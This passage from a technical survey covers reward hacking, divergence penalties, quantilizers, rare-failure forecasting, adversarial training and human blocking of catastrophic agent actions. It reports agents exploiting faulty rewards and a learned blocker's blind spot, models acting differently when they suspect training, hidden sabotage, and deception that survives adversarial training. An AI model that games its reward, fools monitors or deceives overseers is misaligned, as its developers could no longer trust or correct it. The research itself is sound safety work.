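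They produced the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters. They treated an existing reward model as the truth and added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often an answer used the word "the". The training program adjusted the penalty to aim for a fixed KL divergence. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it filled its answers with the word, and the learned reward passed a billion. Clipping the rewards, as some developers do, would have prevented this.

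### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by the chatbot Llama 2. The smaller model's rewards for random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's rewards for Llama's texts. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards for random tokens had heavy tails, but random tokens are a less realistic starting point than a chatbot's answers.

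They also ran a search program to find token sequences that Starling scored highly, because random samples rarely reach extreme scores. Llama was so unlikely to produce the best sequence that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, and the policy's average learned reward would rise by only about 0.026. Choosing the highest-scoring of many ordinary answers would raise the reward far more for the same divergence.

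This is reasonable evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed too, and that future reward models may differ. Even if the errors are heavy-tailed, training might not find the low-divergence policies described in their proof.

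Light tails don't make a learned reward safe either. Gao and colleagues found that true scores fell under optimisation, which should not have happened if errors were light-tailed and independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues infer that the errors probably depend on how good an answer is, and that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF works as well as it does. A study of tails also wouldn't have detected the railway, because its learned reward is an unremarkable 2 and its extreme true loss doesn't appear in any plot of learned rewards.

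Developers can rule out catastrophic Goodhart by capping the learned reward, but this may introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. If its reward for profits and losses has fixed limits, every loss past the lower limit gets the same reward, so the agent has no incentive to keep such a loss from growing.

### Stricter measures of distance

Another option is to measure distance in a way that makes large increases in probability expensive. The chi-squared divergence is

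χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1

For the response that went from one in a billion to one in a thousand, it is about 1,000, compared with a KL divergence of 0.013. It also limits how much the average of any reward can change:

change in average reward ≤ √( χ² × variance of the reward under π₀ )

In the example the variance is 0.1, so the limit is √(1,000 × 0.1) = 10, which is exactly what the policy gained. If developers had capped χ² at 0.1, the response could have appeared at most about once in 100,000 times, and the policy could have gained at most 0.1.

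*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies Rényi divergences, a family of measures that each have a number called the order. Order 1 is the KL divergence, order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), and higher orders are more sensitive to large increases in probability. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on a Rényi divergence of suitable order keeps the expected learned reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. They also trained language models on artificially heavy-tailed rewards and on rewards that certain token sequences could inflate. In both cases, higher-order penalties kept the learned reward closer to the gold reward than the KL penalty did.

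### Quantilizers

As the order goes to infinity, the Rényi divergence depends only on the largest factor by which any output has become more likely. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, an agent that limits this factor directly. It ranks actions by their learned reward and picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution, which might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it.

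No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ expected harm of the trusted distribution / q

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), sampling from the top 10% of actions can be at most 10 times as harmful as sampling from the trusted distribution, and sampling from the top 1% can be at most 100 times as harmful. If people cause a particular disaster in one decision out of a million, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes it in at most one out of ten thousand. This bound holds even if the learned reward ranks every disastrous action highest, and nobody has to know which actions are disastrous.

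A quantilizer with q = 1% has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from its trusted distribution. That is more than 300 times the divergence that made the worthless response a million times more likely, yet the quantilizer could make that response at most 100 times more likely. Similarly, best-of-n sampling can't make any answer more than n times as likely. But *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that when n is large, the chosen answers can become very unlike typical ones.

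The guarantee can be weak if the trusted distribution includes harmful behaviour, even rarely. Suppose couriers forget to shut a gate on 1% of deliveries, those deliveries are the fastest, and the learned reward counts speed but not gates. A quantilizer with q = 1% would then leave the gate open every time, which the bound allows.

Carefully chosen demonstrations don't entirely solve this. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) treats the true reward as the learned reward plus a hidden remainder. If the remainder is never positive and averages −h under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer's average true reward is at least its average learned reward minus h/q. No other strategy has a better guarantee under these conditions. But people's actions may also do good that the learned reward omits, and a quantilizer can lose those benefits while keeping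 the harms. Carey proves that if the remainder can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

Repeated choices weaken the protection. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1% if the risk per decision is one in a million, and about 63% if it is one in ten thousand. The problem is worse when a disaster requires several unusual actions in a row. Suppose it takes three, and people take each one independently 1% of the time. People then cause the disaster once in a million attempts, but a quantilizer that applies q = 1% separately to each action could cause it on every attempt. Applying q once to the whole sequence restores the bound of one in ten thousand, but the agent then has to compare complete plans, and the number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length.

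The bound also limits how often a quantilizer takes brilliant actions. With q = 1%, a solution that people would find once in a million attempts can appear at most once in ten thousand. If the learned rewards of people's actions follow a normal distribution, this quantilizer's actions average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. Reducing q to 0.01% raises the average to only 4.0, while the permitted harm becomes 100 times as large. The forum post *when to use quantilization* concludes that quantilizing beats imitation only if some fairly common actions are much better than average.

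Carey tested this in three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately wrong reward. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards, and an ordinary reinforcement learning agent learned to lean until it fell over. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the best-scoring fraction q of human demonstrations. They got more true reward than the ordinary agents in all three tasks, but rarely more than a network that imitated every demonstration. The clear exception was the hopping robot with q = 1%, or about 38 of the 3,835 demonstrations. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

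### Limiting where a policy ends up

Two policies can act similarly in every situation and still lead to very different situations. Suppose a robot takes 100 steps. Its old policy steps left or right with equal probability, and its new one steps left 60% of the time. The KL divergence between them is only 0.02 nats per step. After 100 steps, the robot is at least 30 steps to the left of its starting point 0.2% of the time under the old policy and 18% of the time under the new one. If a railway lies 30 steps to the left, this slight change in each action makes the robot about 100 times as likely to end up at or beyond it.

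*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a simulator of diabetes treatment in which the learned reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy could stay close to the original policy's doses, giving only slightly less insulin each time, and still leave patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The paper proposes penalising differences in how much of its total time each policy spends in a given situation taking a given action.

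They prove a guarantee for this penalty. Let ρ be the correlation between the learned and true rewards under the original policy, and measure gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · ( learned gain − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) )

where χ² compares how often the two policies take each action in each situation. If ρ is 0.8, the learned gain is 0.5 and χ² is 0.25, the true gain is at least (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.25. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no limit on actions alone can give a guarantee like this in general.

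The weak point is ρ, because nobody can measure it without the true reward and a rare error can change it enormously. Suppose true rewards for ordinary jobs have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the learned reward is exactly right for them. One job in 10,000 is the railway, with a learned reward of 2 and a true reward of −1,000. The real correlation is about 0.09, but a test that misses the railway would give 1, which would imply that no penalty is necessary. If the original policy never goes to the railway, even the correct ρ doesn't reflect the error. The guarantee then depends on the new policy never going there either, because any chance of going there makes χ² infinite.

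Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. When a chatbot gives a single answer to each prompt, its policy doesn't influence which prompts it gets, so limiting its actions is equivalent to limiting the situations it visits.

| Policy | Traffic control (thousands) | Pandemic response | Glucose control (thousands) | Chatbot | Grid world |
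|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the disastrous results of unrestricted training. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the KL penalty on actions did little more than preserve the original policy, while the penalty on visited situations allowed real improvement. However, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strength for each penalty using the true reward, which developers normally can't see. The χ² penalty on visited situations did well over a wider range of strengths, so it should be easier to use without that information. The choice between penalising actions and penalising visited situations will also matter more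 for language models that hold long conversations or use tools, because their earlier actions affect the situations they face later.

### Tests in 2026

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward function that has correlation ρ with the learned one. This leads to a similar penalty but a tighter guarantee:

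true gain ≥ ρ · learned gain − √(1 − ρ²) · √( χ² − (learned gain)² )

With the numbers from the previous example, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.25 to 0.4. In five simulated environments, their policies had better worst-case returns than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' method. The guarantee still doesn't cover situations the original policy never visits, because the correlation doesn't constrain the rewards there.

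A penalty on distance can also fail because real improvements and exploits both require a policy to change. Suppose a real improvement raises the learned reward by 2 at a distance of 3 from the original policy, and an exploit raises it by 5 at a distance of 4. The improvement scores higher than the original policy only if the penalty is below 2/3 per unit of distance, but it scores higher than the exploit only if the penalty is above 3, so no penalty ranks the improvement first. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested for this problem in several grid worlds by training a safe policy, an exploiting policy and one that maximised the true reward. In many cases, no strength of a penalty based on visited situations ranked the policy that maximised the true reward above both of the others.

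Some researchers therefore try to keep the policy where the learned reward is accurate, rather than close to the old policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives a link between a reward model's accuracy and how flat the training objective is around the final policy. The objective is flatter when small changes to the policy's parameters change it less. Steering training towards flat regions led to answers that a GPT model preferred more often, and stopped a policy from exploiting an AI judge in mathematics tasks. The preference result depends on the GPT model's judgement, which may also contain errors.

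Other methods lower the learned reward itself for unfamiliar outputs. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* trained a reward model to avoid overestimating such outputs, and policies trained on it did better without a KL penalty than with one. *From Curiosity to Caution* subtracts a penalty from the reward of atypical answers before choosing the best of n. The penalty works only if it is large for answers the reward model overrates and small for good ones, so a good but unusual answer can still lose to a familiar one.

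## Finding rare failures and training against them

A quantilizer that can make disasters 100 times as likely is safe only if disasters were extremely unlikely under the trusted distribution. Ordinary testing is a poor way to check this, because even after a long run of tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be too high for wide use.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a system fails on each use with probability p, independently of other uses. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

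(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 clean tests, p could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million uses.

If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the system has to get through its whole deployment without one. For a 95% chance of getting through a million uses, the probability of failure per use, p, must be below about 1 in 20 million. Establishing that takes about 58 million tests with no failures. The same ratio, about 58 tests for each use, applies to a deployment of any size.

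Commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Supporting that figure with test flights alone would take three billion hours without one, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) treats the aviation target only as an analogy, because AI lacks comparable accident statistics, a well-defined list of failure modes and stable operating conditions.

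Unstable conditions weaken even the 3/n bound, which assumes that the test distribution matches real use. Suppose every failure comes from one kind of request, and users send that kind 100 times as often after release as it appeared in the test. The bound then rises from 0.03% to 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million uses. If the test contained no such requests, it gives no bound. A policy can itself cause such a change, as the delivery robot did by choosing the railway. Developers can also undermine the bound by fixing a failure and rerunning the same tests, because they have adjusted the system to those cases.

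Navaie rightly argues that no finite set of tests can fully establish the safety of a general-purpose system, since its possible inputs are effectively unlimited. Developers still need to know whether a risk is closer to one in a thousand or one in a billion, and they can learn more from a test than how many cases failed.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request today might comply once in 10,000 attempts at the same request. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to forecast failures in deployments far larger than the test. They call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, p, and convert it into a score:

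ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of very high and very low values, suggests that the highest score often rises by about the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it. Here is a made-up example:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
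| 100 | 1 in 8.9 million | −2.77 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 | −2.08 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 55 | −1.39 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 7 | −0.69 |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries could estimate the first two rows and forecast the others by adding 0.69 to the score for each successive row. If the developer had instead sampled one answer to each query, they would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the highest among 90,000. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, some of the remaining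 forecasts must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

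They also found that a deployment can be risky even when no single query is. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing the instructions, the chance that at least one produces them is 86%.

Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the evaluation, and always drew the queries for both from the same distribution. Even when the distributions match, the forecast can fail if a rare kind of query is much more dangerous than the rest. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on toxic prompts from real users, scoring each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

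A better forecasting method may not help if the test includes only gates with lawns behind them, because the robot's scores there may carry no information about the railway. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model so that its risks can be forecast accurately. They repeatedly split a large collection of inputs into a small set representing the test and a large set representing deployment. Each time, they use the small set to forecast the highest risks in the large one, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

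Training can reduce the forecast error by making the model more dangerous in the test. In a version without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore ignores any part of an update that is meant to raise an input's risk.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested this in a game where a language model has to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were powerful attacks found by a search program, so a test set of 44 prompts would contain none about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 would contain about three. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to lower the risk, or correcting the forecast afterwards, reduced it by a factor of less than 6. In a grid world with rare traps, the factor was 14, about the same as for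 ordinary training on the return. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

A model can also lower its risk score without becoming safer. The password score was based on only the first word of a reply, so the model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. The original revealed the password in 388 of them and the trained version in none. But the method needs training inputs that include the dangerous kind, so it can't find a danger that nobody thought to include.

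### Estimating probabilities from a model's internals

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, want to estimate the probability of a failure without finding any example of it. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) uses the example of an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest building a doomsday device. Suppose a detector flags a suggestion only if 20 internal features of the model are all strongly active, and each is strongly active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a flagged suggestion is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to confirm by testing.

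The estimate is reliable only if the features activate independently. If one input in 10,000 activates all 20 features together, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁴.

A more general version works through the network layer by layer. It starts with a probability distribution over inputs, approximates the resulting distribution of activations in the first layer, and uses each layer's approximation to produce the next until it reaches the detector's output. The simplest approximation treats the activations in each layer as jointly normal. But an approximation that fits typical activations well may leave out a feature that matters only in a disaster. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its methods had not beaten importance sampling, an older technique, in its experiments.

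Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes failures more common, then corrects the estimated failure rate for that change. Suppose one kind of input causes failures and makes up one in a million inputs in normal use. If a tester raises that to one in ten, 1,000 samples will contain about 100 failures. The tester has made these inputs 100,000 times as common, so each failure counts as 1/100,000 of a failure, and the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million.

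*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared the two approaches on language models with one, two or four layers. Each approach was used to estimate how often random text of a given kind, such as Spanish words or Python code, would make a particular token the model's top prediction for the next token. The true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each approach was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would usually have found no cases.

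Their best activation-based method splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 real activations produce over four billion artificial ones. The table gives the average loss, where lower is better. Underestimating a probability by a factor of ten gives a loss of 6.7, and overestimating it by the same factor gives a loss of 1.4.

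| Model | Same estimate for every token | Recombined activations | Best importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 2.49 | 1.70 | 1.37 |
| Two layers | 2.59 | 2.09 | 1.65 |
| Four layers | 2.62 | 2.16 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best every time but was still far from precise. A loss of 1.48 is equivalent to overestimating every probability about elevenfold. The scores also somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that developers wouldn't have these in practice.

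Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches a rare event in stages, as one could break a one-in-a-million event into six one-in-ten steps. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token, varies them, and repeats. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, it beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombining activations could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer checking for catastrophes might prefer that bias, even though it would cause more false alarms.

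Importance sampling works only if it finds some inputs that cause the failure, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but we can estimate the probability of that code as about 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random. This is a good reason to keep working on estimates from a model's internals. However, both studies tested only single-token outputs of tiny models, while the failures that worry developers may involve long sequences of actions.

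### Learning with catastrophes

Developers can also search for situations where a system fails. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argued that standard tests of reinforcement learning agents are very inefficient at detecting rare catastrophic failures and can create a false sense of safety. It proposed adversarial testing, in which an adversary looks for failures. In adversarial training, developers also train the system on the failures found.

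In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a general model of this process called learning with catastrophes. A catastrophe here is an event so bad that it must not happen even once. The agent acts in a series of episodes, each producing a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of everything the agent observed and did. A judge, possibly a person, can say whether any transcript is catastrophic, even if the events in it never happened. The judge should call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible.

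The agent can't consult the judge during a real episode because there may not be time. Its performance has two measures, the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs. Christiano assumes that some policies never lead to a catastrophe whatever the environment does, and the aim is for the agent to do as well as the best of these.

With unlimited computing power, a simple algorithm would find rare failures and train the agent against them. Before each real episode, the algorithm runs the agent in every possible environment. If a transcript is catastrophic, the algorithm adds it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and starts the search again. The real episode begins only when the search finds no catastrophic transcripts.

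The loop ends because the agent learns from every catastrophe the search finds. A competent learner needs only a limited number of these lessons to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, so the search can succeed at most that many times, plus the number of real episodes. We don't need to assume anything about how often dangerous situations occur, because the search covers all of them.

The loop could also reveal that the railway is dangerous, which the couriers' behaviour could not. A judge can read an imaginary transcript of a robot crossing the railway and label the crossing catastrophic without anyone going near the tracks.

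If an episode has 50 observations with ten possible values each, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, too many to search exhaustively. Christiano therefore suggests using an adversary, a second AI system that plays the part of the environment. The adversary gets a reward of 1 for each transcript that the judge calls catastrophic and −1 for each that the judge doesn't, so it learns where the agent is weak. The agent trains on every catastrophe the adversary finds. The real episode begins once the adversary has failed in enough games.

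If the adversary fails 300 times in a row with a fixed strategy, the 3/n bound limits its chance of success to about 1% per game. The real environment could still produce a situation that the adversary would never try, so the method depends on the adversary being at least as likely to cause a catastrophe as the real environment is.

### Where the judge and the search can fail

A person may be able to judge a weak system's transcripts, but a more capable system could do something catastrophic that looks harmless. Christiano proposes giving this job to a team of people and AI assistants that is more competent than the system in training and has some way of understanding what it is doing. The assistants would already have to be trustworthy.

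The Alignment Research Center also doesn't know how to build a suitable detector, but it doesn't need one that catches every instance. Suppose an AI system is so good at hiding sabotage that the detector would catch it only one time in a trillion. A reliable estimate of that probability could still reveal the problem, and developers could train the system to lower the probability.

Another objection is that a safe policy may not exist. If the judge looks only at outcomes and the environments are unrestricted, some will produce a disaster whatever the agent does. For example, a train's brakes might fail just as someone steps onto the track. Developers must either restrict the environments or have the judge decide whether the agent's choice was unreasonable given what it knew. Christiano's definition already requires a terrible decision, which is harder to recognise than an accident.

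Even with a perfect judge, the search can miss failures. Users may try inputs that developers never considered, and attackers may search harder than developers did. An AI system might also behave well because it suspects it is in training. Wu and Hilton note that defences trained against one search method generally transfer poorly to others. Jones and colleagues note that a search can also find failures too rare to matter. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing severe failures may be dangerous even during a test.

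An AI system trained on a faulty reward may know that an action is catastrophic and take it anyway. Some critics doubt that special training is necessary, since a system that accepts correction would probably know enough to avoid obvious catastrophes, but they assume that developers have already solved much of the problem.

### How many trials a learner needs

The loop gives every catastrophe a reward of −1, although its true value might be −1,000 or far worse. Learning directly from such large losses can take an enormous number of trials. Suppose a learner has to choose one of several policies after a trial period in which catastrophes do no real harm, perhaps because they happen in a simulation. It scores each policy by

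R − C/τ

where R is the ordinary reward, C is the probability of a catastrophe and τ sets how much risk is tolerable. If τ is one in a million, a certain catastrophe costs a million units of reward. For a standard learning algorithm, the number of trials grows with

(b + 1/τ)²

where b is the largest possible ordinary reward. With b = 1, this is about a trillion.

Jessica Taylor, who proposed the quantilizer, suggested concentrating the trials where catastrophes are likely. The learner starts with a guess about which situations cause them, samples from that guess, and corrects the results as in importance sampling. It also limits the penalty in any trial, because once a policy is clearly worse than a safe one, it doesn't matter how much worse. The number of trials then grows with

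(b + a(b + ε))²

where ε is the loss the learner accepts and a measures how bad the guess can be: every situation must get at least 1/a of its true share of the catastrophes. With a = 10 and ε = 0.1, the expression is 12², or 144.

The comparison exaggerates the improvement. To check that a policy is safe, a learner could try it repeatedly, which would take a number of trials proportional to 1/τ, or about a million here. Taylor's approach still needs far fewer, but only if the guess is reasonable for every policy. If the guess leaves out the railway, no finite value of a is large enough.

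A later version has no separate trial period. An adversary can choose new circumstances at every step, and the learner either acts for real or uses the step to check for danger, which earns no reward. The learner also needs estimates of how often to check, and these must never be too low or, overall, much too high. Over T steps, the number of checks and the lost reward then both grow no faster than about T^(5/6), however small τ is. Ignoring constant factors, the learner would spend at most a tenth of its steps on checks if T is a million, and a hundredth if T is a trillion.

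Both versions assume that at least one policy carries no risk of catastrophe. For many systems, doing nothing is such a policy, but a self-driving car can't safely stop in the middle of a motorway.

### Penalties and forgetting

An agent can learn to avoid a catastrophe and later forget. Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016) studied this in *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, using agents that estimate Q-values with a neural network. As such an agent improves, catastrophes become rare in its training data, and its estimates of how bad they are can drift until it repeats the actions that cause them.

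Their remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability F that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a certain number of moves. Half of its training examples always come from the moments before past catastrophes, so it keeps seeing them however rare they become. The agent then learns Q-values from the target

r + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − λ F(s′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and λ sets the strength of the fear.

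In Cart-Pole, a simulation in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, ordinary agents typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times, while some agents with a fear model failed only a few hundred times. In unsuccessful runs, the fear model gave a clear warning only about five moves before a failure, too late to recover. In the video game Seaquest, the fear model raised the agent's score but left its death rate about the same, because the agent eventually accepted more deaths in exchange for more points.

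The method reduces repeated catastrophes, but the agent has to experience some before it can learn to avoid them. Lipton and colleagues also warn that it may not work where a single action can cause a catastrophe from any state, because the fear model would have no period of growing danger to detect.

### Blocking dangerous actions

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried to prevent even the first catastrophe. A person watched an agent learn a video game for about four and a half hours and blocked every catastrophic action before it took effect. Each time, the agent received a penalty and the game continued with a safe action instead. The researchers then trained a neural network, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it supervised the agent from then on.

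The experiments used catastrophes that an agent could avoid at the last moment. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defences. Unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, while supervised agents caused none and still played well. The Pong blocker even stopped an agent that had previously been rewarded for causing catastrophes.

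Saunders and colleagues also trained comparison agents that, after the initial supervision, received large penalties for catastrophic actions but were not blocked from taking them. These agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes. Tests with the supervised Pong agent suggested that forgetting was the cause. It attempted about 12 catastrophes per 1,000 games while it was still learning. The rate fell to 3 with learning switched off, and to zero when the agent also stopped choosing its actions at random.

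Road Runner was harder. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, but agents can score more by dying at the right moment, because they then repeat that level instead of facing a harder one. An early blocker, which was a learned model of a person's judgement, prevented the usual way of dying on purpose. After 16 million frames, optimisation led the agent to exploit an error in this model by waiting for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the blocker failed to recognise the danger.

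After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames of training data, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. This was 50 times lower than the 0.005 rate of an agent without supervision, but supervision that allows one death every 10,000 frames would be useless for preventing real catastrophes.

Human time is another limit. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

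time per observation × observations per catastrophic attempt × attempts needed

In Pong, a person needed 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per dangerous move × 120 dangerous moves, or about 4.4 hours. The untrained agent made dangerous moves often, so it quickly provided the 120 examples the blocker needed. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it made only about one such move in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples from it would have taken a person about 110 days. Because it takes longer to find an agent's remaining mistakes by watching as the agent improves, Saunders and colleagues suggest having agents seek out catastrophes early, possibly in a simulation.

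### Adversarial training of language models

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) applied adversarial training to a language model that continued stories. The researchers trained a classifier to filter out continuations in which someone gets injured, then searched for injuries it missed and trained it further on those examples. This didn't worsen the classifier's performance on ordinary stories. The paper presents the project as a first step and argues that such training encourages a model to avoid catastrophic failures if the search covers the possible catastrophic inputs well enough.

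In the password experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum's method and ordinary training to reduce the risk each lowered the highest probability of revealing a new password under known kinds of attack by about 40 orders of magnitude. The search program had optimised those attacks against the original model, so this result doesn't show how well the trained models would resist a fresh search.

Newer methods reduce the need to find inputs that make a model fail. Wu and Hilton describe one such method, latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations and trains it to behave well anyway. This can work even when the input that would cause such a disturbance is too hard to find, but the model might also learn to resist disturbances that no real input would produce.

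None of this guarantees that a model will behave well outside training. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which deceptive strategies survived adversarial training. The Alignment Research Center hopes that probability estimates could expose a deceptive model, because even a careful one would occasionally mistake a test for real use. But the estimates would have to work for complex behaviour in large models, and researchers have so far tested them mainly on single tokens from models with at most four layers.

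## Acting while the reward is still uncertain

A learner that has little evidence about the reward can keep many possible reward functions, each with a probability. This doesn't make it safer by itself, because if it maximises the average of these functions, weighted by probability, it acts exactly as it would if that average were its only estimate. Uncertainty changes its behaviour only if it avoids actions whose reward varies across these functions, or if it can find out more before it acts.

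### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply this idea to rewards that engineers write by hand. An engineer usually has certain situations in mind and makes sure that the reward leads to good behaviour in them. The written reward, which they call the proxy, is therefore good evidence of what the engineer wants in those situations but weak evidence of what she wants in others. In their example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so a robot that takes her reward literally may drive across it.

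Inverse reward design treats the proxy as an observation and infers the true reward from it. Suppose rewards are weighted sums of features, with true weights w and proxy weights w̃. The robot first works out how a machine trained on the proxy would behave in the designer's environment, and calculates the average total of each feature, φ̃. It then assumes that designers are Boltzmann-rational, so that better proxies are exponentially more likely:

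P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w·φ̃ is the true return that the proxy achieves in the designer's environment, and β is how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every proxy the designer could have written. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

If the designer's environment contains no lava, the total for lava is zero under every proxy. The lava weight is always multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on the exponential or on Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, reading the proxy doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava.

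The formula also leaves the robot with some uncertainty about dangers that were present but rare in the designer's environment. Suppose that environment is the 10,000 gates from the earlier example, and the proxy sends the robot across the railway. This mistake lowers the average reward by only about 0.1 per delivery, so a designer with β = 1 could easily have made it. If the robot initially thought the railway was equally likely to be deadly or a useful short cut worth 2, it would still think there was a 49% chance that the railway was deadly after seeing the proxy. With β = 100, that chance falls below 1 in 10,000, so a robot that overestimates the designer's skill can become almost certain that a deadly railway is safe.

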